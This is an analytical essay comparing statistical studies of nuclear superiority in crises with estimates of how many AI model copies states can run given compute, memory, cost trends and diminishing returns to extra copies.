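CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, compared two rival attempts to test the theory, both published in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization*. In one of them, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied 20 crises from 1945 to 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He drew 52 observations from these crises, each recording whether one state in a pair had the larger arsenal and whether it won. He found that states with larger arsenals were more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional military strength and for how states select themselves into crises. According to *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, they were over ten times more likely than states with smaller arsenals to achieve their basic goals.

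Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied compellence, the use of threats to make another state change course. Their full data set starts in 1918 and contains 210 such threats. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their 2017 book, reports that nuclear-armed states succeeded in 20 percent of their attempts and other states in 32 percent. Nuclear states succeeded only 16 percent of the time against targets without nuclear weapons. In their regressions, Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no benefit from having the larger arsenal when the target was a nuclear power.

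The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig's data include crises that a state won by deterring an attack, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only cases in which a state demanded a change. Most of the threats they count had no nuclear element. In *Standoffs*, the statistical chapter of their book, they explain that many scholars believe nuclear weapons give a state leverage even when nobody mentions them. To test that belief, they had to include every demand by a nuclear state. Their result is evidence against a general advantage from owning nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show how often explicit nuclear threats work.

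Kroenig's finding also depends heavily on a few choices. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and pointed out that each pair of states appears twice, once from each side. The 52 observations therefore describe only 26 pairings, and if one state in a pair wins, the other has usually lost. Superior and inferior states also differed so much in other respects that there were few comparable cases, so the answer depended on the statistical model. Higgins et al. found a more consistent link between winning and having an assured second-strike capability, as a believer in sufficiency would expect.

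Newer cases also give the superiority school little support. Four of Kroenig's 20 crises were in South Asia, and South Asian Voices extended his test to the confrontations between India and Pakistan since 2001. The link between superiority and victory appeared weaker in those confrontations than in the earlier data.

Selection bias is a problem for both camps. Governments don't enter crises at random, and a state that knows it is outmatched may give way before there is a crisis for researchers to record. Strong states may also demand more. In a hypothetical example from an essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both succeed half the time. The strong states gain three times as much even though their success rate is no higher.

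Kroenig called Sechser and Fuhrmann's data set flawed because conventional military power and the stakes of a crisis were poor predictors of success in it. They replied, in Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, that modern theories of bargaining predict this, since states account for power and stakes before a crisis begins and are then influenced more by what they learn from each other's signals. The reply defends the data well but weakens their conclusion about nuclear weapons, because a nuclear arsenal, like conventional strength, could shape events without showing up in the success rates.

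Researchers' own judgments add to the confusion. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley questioned whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings depend on which state they label the challenger. He cited the Cuban crisis, in which Washington demanded that Moscow remove its missiles, but Moscow had started the crisis by sending them. Bell and Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that different kinds of crises follow different logics, which would explain why results vary so much with method or case selection.

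*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser 2024) discards most of the data, counting only demands for a change that came with an explicit or tacit nuclear threat. It finds ten since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the threats exchanged over Cuba in 1962, where both sides got something. A 30 percent success rate is too high to say that nuclear blackmail never works, but ten cases are far too few to test statistically whether arsenal size matters.

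*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), like the paper's earlier version, distinguishes threats that a target could see coming from those that took it by surprise. A government that expects a nuclear threat and stays in the crisis anyway is probably committed, so the balance of forces no longer predicts who will win. A surprised government has to account for the enemy's arsenal all at once, as Japan did in 1945, and a large imbalance may then make it yield. But Downes and Glaser deny that having more weapons matters when both states have large forces that can survive an attack.

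### Four crises at close range

Preble and Ruiz reviewed four crises that Kroenig treats as evidence for the value of superiority. One was the Cuban missile crisis. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's later estimate that the Soviet Union then had 60 to 70 "truly strategic weapons" and the United States about 2,000. Yet on the first day of the crisis, President Kennedy wondered what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me".

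Kennedy also made concessions. He secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, over the objections of advisers who feared that allies would lose faith in the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba, and later wrote that he had extracted a promise from Washington not to invade the island. Kroenig relies on officials such as Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, who said that "our nuclear preponderance was essential", but Dillon did not know about the missile trade. Six other former officials, including McNamara and Bundy, denied in 1982 that nuclear superiority had decided the outcome. Kroenig discounts their statement as partly an attack on Reagan's arms build-up.

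Kennedy's own words are the better evidence of what he thought, but they are weaker evidence about Khrushchev, and the theory depends on Khrushchev's fear of the American arsenal. Preble and Ruiz accept that nuclear coercion may have worked in the crisis, though they find it equally plausible that the Soviet plan would have collapsed by itself. They also describe how a Soviet submarine commander, believing that war had begun, ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused his consent. In brinkmanship theory, governments raise and lower the risk of war, but that day the risk was partly out of their control.

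The 1969 crisis between the Soviet Union and China is the best evidence for the superiority school. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in March and killed 31 people. Over the summer, the Soviets responded with force along the border and signaled that they might strike China's nuclear facilities. In August, a KGB officer in Washington asked what the United States would do if the Soviets attacked them. China had refused to negotiate, but its premier met his Soviet counterpart in September, and border talks began the following month.

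Kroenig calls this "a rare case of successful nuclear compellence". Preble and Ruiz object that China gave up no territory and then kept the Soviets in inconclusive talks for over a decade. They add that Chinese leaders took the threat seriously only after the CIA director revealed that Moscow had been sounding out other governments about an attack. Whether the threat succeeded depends on whether Moscow mainly wanted talks or a settlement. Sechser and Fuhrmann grant that the threat worked but call the victory "feeble".

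The episode can't show that extra warheads help against a rival who already has enough, because China's nuclear forces in 1969 were rudimentary and Beijing had good reason to fear losing them in a first strike. Strategists who believed in sufficiency would also expect the Soviet advantage to matter in that situation. The prospect of a long war against a huge army seems to have held the Soviets back. General Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the general staff, doubted that a few nuclear weapons could defeat a country of China's size.

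The Arab–Israeli war of 1973 is a weaker example. Kroenig credits an American lead of almost two to one in warheads with keeping Soviet troops out of the Middle East. Preble and Ruiz reply that the war was between Israel and Egypt and Syria, and that a false report of Soviet nuclear weapons on their way to Egypt prompted the American nuclear alert. Both superpowers also had conventional and diplomatic reasons to avoid a clash. Even on Kroenig's account, the main American success was to deter the Soviets from intervening.

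The Kargil crisis of 1999 began when Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-administered Kashmir. India drove them out with conventional forces, helped by diplomatic pressure on Pakistan. Much of the record is still secret, but Preble and Ruiz say that neither government reliably knew which had the better nuclear arsenal. If so, nuclear superiority could hardly have decided the outcome.

Preble and Ruiz believe that no crisis can serve as a data point for a general law, because each happened once, under circumstances that will not recur. This also limits their own conclusions. They show that four favourite examples give little support to the claim that superiority helps, but not that it never helps.

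### Two rivals at once

The argument has become urgent again because the United States expects to face two large nuclear powers. In October 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel of 12 experts that included Kroenig, said the country needed a nuclear force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both". Preble and Ruiz complain that the commission was vague about what force would be satisfactory, and that several prominent advocates of expansion give no figure either.

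China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. In 2020 the US Defense Department estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads. By 2024 it estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads and expected over 1,000 by 2030. It had also reported at least 300 new missile silos.

How much this matters depends on what American warheads are for. Suppose 200 surviving warheads would deter either Russia or China. To be able to retaliate against both, the United States would need 400 surviving warheads, even if China went from 200 warheads to 1,000. But to destroy 300 new Chinese silos, with two or three warheads for each, it would need another 600 to 900. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Targeting the new silos alone would have used roughly two-fifths to three-fifths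 of the American total.

The build-up could also reduce the number of weapons that survive an attack, since Russia and China might attack together. In the earlier example, increasing the attacking force from 400 to 800 warheads would reduce the expected number of surviving silos from eight to less than one. The extra warheads would not affect submarines that neither attacker could find.

Preble and Ruiz conclude that a larger American force would provoke countermeasures and make everyone less safe. They see the same danger in the $1.7 trillion programme to modernise US nuclear forces and in President Trump's missile defence plans. But their argument covers only deterring attacks on a state's own territory and forces. The commission also wanted a force that could reassure allies and achieve American objectives if deterrence failed. A threat to fight a nuclear war to defend Taipei or Warsaw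 is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for the destruction of Chicago.

The case for damage limitation is strongest when the United States is defending an ally. An ally's territory is worth less to the United States than its own, so V in the crisis formula is smaller, and C would also have to shrink for the United States to accept the same risk. More warheads could lower C if they destroyed missiles that would otherwise hit American cities. They would lower it very little if those missiles were on submarines or mobile launchers that the United States cannot locate.

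## What it costs to copy an AI system and to run the copies

The cost of duplicating an AI system's weights is different from the cost of running the copies. This distinction is missing from the argument that copies, unlike missiles, are almost free, so a state that can reproduce its best system without limit will soon have as many as it can use.

Copying the weights of even a very large model can take only minutes. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under seven minutes.

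A government that steals a rival's weights could have the file within minutes, but each running copy ties up hardware, so the government can run only as many copies as its own chips allow.

### How many copies a chip can run

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every weight that the model uses takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion of them. A model therefore needs about two operations per active parameter per token, which gives a simple estimate:

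copies = usable compute ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

Suppose an AI chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's widely used H100, and achieves 30 percent of that in practice, or 3 × 10¹⁴. A copy with 10¹¹ active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so writing 50 tokens a second takes 10¹³ operations a second. The chip can therefore run about 30 copies, and a million such chips can run about 30 million.

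People speak at around 150 words a minute, or three to four tokens a second, so these copies write about 15 times as fast as a person talks. Doubling their speed would halve the number of copies. Each chip could run only three copies of a better model with ten times as many active parameters, so a state has to choose between more copies and larger models.

### Why memory lowers the number

The estimate counts only arithmetic, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To generate a token, the hardware has to read the model's weights and the copy's cache from memory. The cache holds intermediate results from everything the copy has read or written so far.

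Many copies running together can share each reading of the model's weights. Epoch AI calculated that, under ideal conditions, a single copy of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips takes about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens, while 869 copies running together each take about 1.3 seconds. An owner whose rack is mostly idle can therefore add copies at very little cost. Once the rack is full, another copy slows down the others or requires more hardware.

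Copies working on different tasks can't share caches in the same way, and each copy's cache grows as it reads. After 8,000 tokens, a copy of Kimi K2.6 has a cache of about 280 megabytes. At 128,000 tokens, the same formula gives 4.5 gigabytes. Once the weights are loaded, the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory can hold about 46,000 of the smaller caches or 2,900 of the larger. Agents, which are copies that work through many steps of a task by themselves, typically have long contexts. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), long agent sessions now dominate AI providers' traffic.

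Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce with this model. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025. The table compares its results with the simple estimate for the same chips, at 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed Epoch AI thought users would accept.

| Basis of the estimate | Tokens written per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
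|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only, at 30 percent use | 200 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written | 500 million | 14 million |

The simple estimate is about ten times too high for short requests and 400 times too high for the longest. Part of the gap comes from processing the input, which the simple estimate also leaves out. The last row is probably too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI assumed that the model had to process all of its input from scratch for each request. An agent's next step mostly repeats text that the chips have already processed. In Quilici and colleagues' test, the hardware could reuse stored results more than 95 percent of the time.

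Measurements on real hardware avoid some of these assumptions. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions to find the largest number of agents a system can serve at a given speed. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, another downloadable Chinese model, and the average request contained about 27,000 tokens of input. Forkast reports that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips supported 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second per agent, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200. AMD's MI355X supported 3,551, although Artificial Analysis set up that system itself and expects AMD's results to improve. The number of copies a state can run from one power station therefore depends heavily on which chips it can buy.

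### Fifty million geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner". The country represents AI running in a data centre, and he didn't calculate the 50 million. In his definition of powerful AI, he says only that the resources used to train a model could run "millions" of copies of it, which he says matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. He also assumes that each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can act independently or cooperate with the others.

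By the simple estimate, 50 million copies of the model in the example would need about 1.7 million H100s, almost exactly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But the estimate assumes 50 tokens a second, which is near the slow end of Amodei's range if human speed is measured by talking. At 100 times the speed of speech, the same chips would run only about seven million copies. Memory limits would reduce both numbers of copies further, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and a model with more active parameters would also reduce them.

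Hardware growth works in the other direction. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and two more years at that rate would multiply it by 16. At the measured 91,507 agents per megawatt, 50 million agents would need about 550 megawatts for chips and memory, not counting cooling or networking. OpenAI's data centres already had 1,900 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. On the AMD system the same agents would need about 14,000 megawatts. Amodei's "millions" therefore looks realistic for a large AI company in 2027. Fifty million is feasible if copies of a genius take no more computing than DeepSeek V4 Pro and work at 20 tokens a second, but nobody knows how large a model of that ability would have to be. A company that devoted all its chips to these copies would also have none left for training the next model.

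### Falling prices

The cost of running AI of a given quality is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

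The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Estimates also vary with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. It also cites work in which token prices for constant performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Prices do not necessarily follow costs. Nils H. Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors' money allows AI companies to sell at a loss.

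Cost declines this fast do end scarcity for a job of fixed size and difficulty. Suppose an intelligence agency needs 1,000 copies of today's model to translate its intercepts. Even if costs fall at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, the same work will cost about 1 percent as much in three years, an expense the agency could ignore.

The chips that run an old model could instead run the newest one or train its successor, so the owner of a copy gives up the best alternative use of the hardware. Hardware has not become plentiful. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year. It estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It called these figures highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models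 being used. Still, Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* found that developers saw such limits as signs of a shortage.

Companies have responded to cheaper AI by running more of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a buyer's spending quadruples in a year while the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold, the buyer can buy 52 times as much AI of last year's quality, though much of the money actually goes to better models and to training. This spending is evidence of commercial demand, but it doesn't prove that a government would gain any advantage over its rivals by running 52 times as much AI.

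The price decline matters least when a state cares about its position relative to a rival. If one country can run 900 million copies and another 100 million, and both become 13 times as efficient, the ratio is still 9 to 1. Cheaper AI changes the ratio only if one side benefits more than the other, and whether the ratio affects the outcome depends on the contest.

### Who holds the compute

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI thinks the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. If all 16 million ran the model in the example, the simple estimate would give 480 million copies, or about one for every 17 people on Earth. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the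 limit on copies is rising quickly.

The frontier laboratories of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over a million H100s, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the chips sold and Meta about a tenth, but both also use their chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers. Much of the compute that these laboratories did not use is American-owned and could run copies of a frontier model if its owners or the government chose to use it that way.

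China has far less computing power than the United States, though published estimates of the ratio range from 3.5 to 16. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much as China, and that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter export controls, cites a study that found a ratio of about 11 if the United States adopts them.

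| Ratio | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | The whole country | The whole country |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading laboratory | One counterpart |
| 16 to 1 | The top laboratories together | Chinese laboratories together, including compute rented abroad |
| 11 to 1 | The whole country | China's AI sector, if Washington further restricts its access to American compute |

The ratios of 9 and 11 are consistent. If American compute stayed the same, tighter controls that cut China's compute by about 18 percent would raise the ratio from 9 to 11.

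A ninefold American lead in national compute is also compatible with a 3.5-fold lead between laboratories. If China has 100 units of compute and the United States 900, and the laboratories being compared have 40 and 140, then the Chinese laboratory has 40 percent of its country's compute and the American one has 16 percent. That difference is plausible because American compute is spread over several frontier laboratories, cloud customers and companies with other uses for it.

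The 16-to-1 ratio is harder to reconcile with the 3.5-to-1 ratio. If five American laboratories had 140 units of compute each, they would have 700 in total, and a ratio of 16 to 1 would leave about 44 for all the Chinese laboratories combined. But one of them already has 40 in this example. Both ratios could be right if a single Chinese laboratory held nearly all of the Chinese laboratories' compute, but more likely the two estimates count compute differently. For a laboratory inside a large company, an estimate might count all the chips the parent owns or only those the laboratory uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats chips sold, owned and used as separate questions for this reason.

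Production figures make the gap look even larger. Anthropic cites an analysis that expected Huawei to produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But each figure compares one year's output from two companies, and Chinese laboratories also use imported chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

The national ratio is the most relevant to how many copies each country could run, and it may understate the American advantage. Compute totals usually count operations per second, but memory often limits the number of agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Nvidia's Blackwell chips,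 which include the GB200 and GB300, provide about 73 percent of the capacity for agents but only half of the raw compute, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on these findings. By this index, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, though in a test with the model Kimi K3 it reached only about half of the predicted throughput. American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, and according to Anthropic, Chinese companies can't yet make the fastest kind of memory at scale. If so, an advantage of 9 to 1 in operations could be a larger advantage in agents.

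The ratio also depends on how each government organises its compute. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. In the example above, a Chinese project with all 100 units would face an American laboratory with 140, and the advantage would shrink to 1.4 to 1. But pooling for research would leave China with fewer chips to run copies for other purposes. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over, or 850 units against 50 in the example. If five American laboratories each matched the Chinese effort, the remaining advantage would be 13 to 1.

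The weights can therefore be "reproduced without limit", and in practice the same may soon be true of copies that do a fixed job at today's level of ability. But compute limits how many copies a state can run at once, especially copies of its best model. A state with more compute can run more copies even after a rival has obtained the same weights. And because each additional copy uses hardware that could do other work, a state may have good reason to stop adding copies long before they become useless.

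## How much more work additional copies do

How soon extra copies stop being useful depends on the work they do. Suppose a state gives one problem to many copies of the same model and needs only one of them to solve it. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1 percent, 100 copies have a 63 percent chance of solving the problem at least once, and 300 copies have a 95 percent chance.

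After that, more copies add little. Every 69 additional copies halve the remaining chance of failure, so another 300 would raise the success rate by less than five percentage points. On a single problem, additional copies bring diminishing returns, much as additional warheads aimed at Soviet factories did.

Most organisations have a long list of problems, some much harder than others. Imagine a list where p is 10 percent for a fifth of the problems, 1 percent for a fifth, 0.1 percent for a fifth and 0.01 percent for a fifth, and the model can't solve the last fifth at all.

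| Attempts at each problem | Share of the list solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 80% |

Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase solves nearly another fifth of the list. The copies begin solving one group of problems before they finish the previous one, so returns diminish but don't stop until 80 percent of the list is solved and only the impossible problems remain. A state that keeps finding problems slightly too hard for it could therefore benefit from more copies for a long time, though each similar gain would take ten times as many attempts as the last.

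### Experiments with repeated attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured curves like this one using models that are now long outdated. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3 attempt mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times each. They also had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct make 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software faults, and used automatic tests to check whether the fixes worked. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with one attempt.

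The faults clearly varied a lot in difficulty. If each attempt had a 15.9 percent chance of fixing any given fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Even with a 1 percent chance per attempt, 250 attempts would fix a fault 92 percent of the time, so most of the unfixed faults must have had a lower chance than that, and some may have been impossible for this model.

More attempts can sometimes replace a better model. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, fixed 26.7 percent for $51. When Brown and colleagues gave a small and a large version of Llama 3 the same amount of computation, the small version did better on all three mathematics tests because it could make more attempts, but the large one almost always did better on competitive programming.

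Extra attempts did not help every model. Brown and colleagues tested eight models from an older family called Pythia on the programming problems, and none solved any in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. Extra attempts did help the same family in mathematics, where one of its smallest models solved 0.27 percent of problems with one attempt and 57 percent with 10,000.

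After ten thousand failures, p is probably below about 0.03 percent, though not necessarily zero. For problems like these, a better model helps far more than additional copies. If a new model raises p from 0.001 percent to 1 percent, 100 copies of it do as well as 100,000 copies of the old one.

### Errors that copies share

The formula assumes that one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share the same gaps in knowledge and many of the same habits. Randomness in how the model generates text makes the attempts differ, but a misconception from training can turn up in all of them. Such a misconception has the same effect as the guidance error that makes a third missile miss along with the first two.

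Suppose that all copies go wrong in the same way on 30 percent of problems, and that on the rest each copy succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that at least one of k copies solves a random problem is then 0.7 × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ), which never exceeds 70 percent. The owner might get past that limit by using a different model or giving the copies different information.

Shared errors also make voting less useful. If each of 101 copies independently has a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if all the copies know the answers to the same 60 percent of the questions and hold the same wrong belief about the rest, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single copy. Voting works best when the copies make different mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*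 (2025) cites earlier work in which five agents scored 89 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, because voting corrected individual errors.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Suppose p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1 percent, and a checker accepts every right answer along with 2 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones. Another 90,000 attempts would not change the proportions. If p is 0.01 percent, the same checker accepts one right answer and about 200 wrong ones out of 10,000 attempts. Harder problems therefore need better checks as well as more copies.

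Brown and colleagues saw this happen on a set of mathematics problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the smaller Llama model produced at least one right answer for 82.9 percent of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts it did so for 98.4 percent. They then tried two common ways of picking a final answer, which were taking the most frequent one and having a second model score them all. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the method that improved more went from 40.5 percent of problems correct to 41.4 percent. Neither method could reliably pick out the right answer, even though 10,000 attempts almost always included one.

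Formal mathematics avoids this problem because a program can verify every step of a proof. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam expects superhuman AI in fields like this, where checking is nearly perfect and machines can generate unlimited practice material. He mentions OpenAI's AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Finding working software can be similar if the tests are good. Governments also have questions whose answers no program can check in advance, such as whether a rival's leader is bluffing. On those questions, 10,000 analyses may be little more useful than ten.

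### When teams of agents help

Copies can also divide up a job. If the job is to process 1,000 separate documents, 1,000 copies can finish it in the time one copy needs for a single document. If each step depends on the one before, extra copies can't shorten the job this way, but they can make it more reliable. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95 percent of the time completes all 20 only 36 percent of the time. With two independent attempts at each step and a reliable check to choose between them, the figure rises to 95 percent.

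Teams in practice have worse checks, and their members also have to exchange messages and agree on a plan. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes the most systematic comparison so far, which covered 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five ways of organising the agents and nine models. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did. Teams did better than single agents whose accuracy was below about 45 percent and worse than those above it.

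A simple model shows why there might be such a point. Suppose a team completes 18 percent of the tasks a single agent fails, but misunderstandings and lost information make it fail 22 percent of the tasks the agent completes. If the agent alone succeeds 20 percent of the time, the team gains about 14 percentage points and loses about 4, whereas at 80 percent it gains about 4 and loses about 18. The gains and losses are equal when the agent alone succeeds 45 percent of the time. As models improve, teams of this kind should become less useful for today's tasks, though they may still help with harder ones.

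In all 260 configurations, agents received a task and then worked without a user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* also warns that comparisons between teams and single agents depend on what the experimenters hold constant, because teams process many more tokens. If a team of five uses five times the computation, it should be compared with a single agent given the same amount, perhaps as five separate attempts. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills for particular jobs could approximate a team's performance while using significantly fewer tokens, but the agent began to choose the wrong skill once the library had too many similar ones.

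The most ambitious demonstrations of 2026 involved building large programs. Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #170* that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan investigated the claim and found it was mostly publicity, with a little truth to it.

AI companies' own use of agents is better evidence that running large numbers of them can be useful. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian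 report on the company's data. Most of these agents work on separate pieces of a project for a human who sets the direction. This avoids much of the coordination overhead, but the amount of human attention available then limits how many copies are worth running.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Even a perfectly organised team can run short of things other than workers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei compares this to an air force that hires more pilots when it has no spare planes. He proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much additional intelligence helps with a given task, and over what period. He treats the number of AI workers and their ability together because the same obstacles eventually limit both.

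He lists five constraints. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time because cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many have to happen in sequence. Some questions lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and institutions slow work down, as they do in clinical trials. Physical laws set limits that no amount of thought can remove, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

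Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much such obstacles matter. If AI speeds up a share s of a project by a factor of n, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1/((1 − s) + s/n) times as fast.

| Share of the project AI can speed up | That share goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
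| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and five of those years go to trials that nobody can shorten. A hundred times as many copies might reduce the other five years to a few weeks, but the drug would still take over five years. If trials took only 1 percent of the ten years, the same increase in copies could make the project about 50 times as fast.

The law covers a single project, so a larger workforce may still help. A state with ten times as many copies can't finish one trial ten times sooner, but it can develop other drugs at the same time if it has the laboratories. In biology, Amodei thinks major tools such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes, appear about once a year and produce more than half of the field's progress. Most of them don't depend on each other, so many researchers could pursue them in parallel. People had known of CRISPR in bacteria since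 the 1980s, but nobody saw its use for another 25 years, which suggests to him that a shortage of insight caused the delay. He believes many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

Amodei also expects the obstacles to weaken over time. AI could design laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Extra copies would at first have to wait for slow experiments, but some could eventually work on making the experiments faster. His biological examples are guesses about future discoveries, but they make it hard to argue that extra copies will stop adding output simply because some obstacle exists today.

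AI researcher François Chollet has suggested that intelligence itself has a limit. Asia Times quotes him comparing increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which helps less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He adds that neither people nor machines have reached that limit yet, and that machines would have other advantages, such as speed. If he is right, the gains from better models will eventually level off too, but he doesn't estimate how far away that point is.

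### Research speed and compute

AI research avoids several of the obstacles Amodei describes. Its experiments run on computers and don't need clinical trials. Its product is a better model, which can then replace every running copy. More copies can therefore lead to a model that solves problems the old one couldn't have solved in any number of attempts.

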